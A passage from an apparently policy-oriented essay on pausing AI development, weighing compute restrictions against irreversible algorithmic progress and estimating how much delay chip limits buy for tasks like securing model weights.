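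Scher's claim is therefore right about a halt meant to last, but the restrictions don't all have to start at the same time. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, while some failures of hardware monitoring can be corrected. A government that restricts chips first can restrict research later, but it can't take back what researchers have published in the meantime.

People usually defend a partial restriction by saying that it is still worth having if somebody uses the delay to prepare. Whether they are right depends on how long the preparation takes. Mozilla took only weeks to fix the Firefox flaws that Claude Mythos found, so even the shortest delay in the first table would have been enough. Protecting model weights from the most capable states takes much longer, perhaps five years by RAND's 2024 estimate. To gain five years by limiting computing alone, a government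 would need a gap of about 240-fold if g is 3, and about a million-fold if g is 16.
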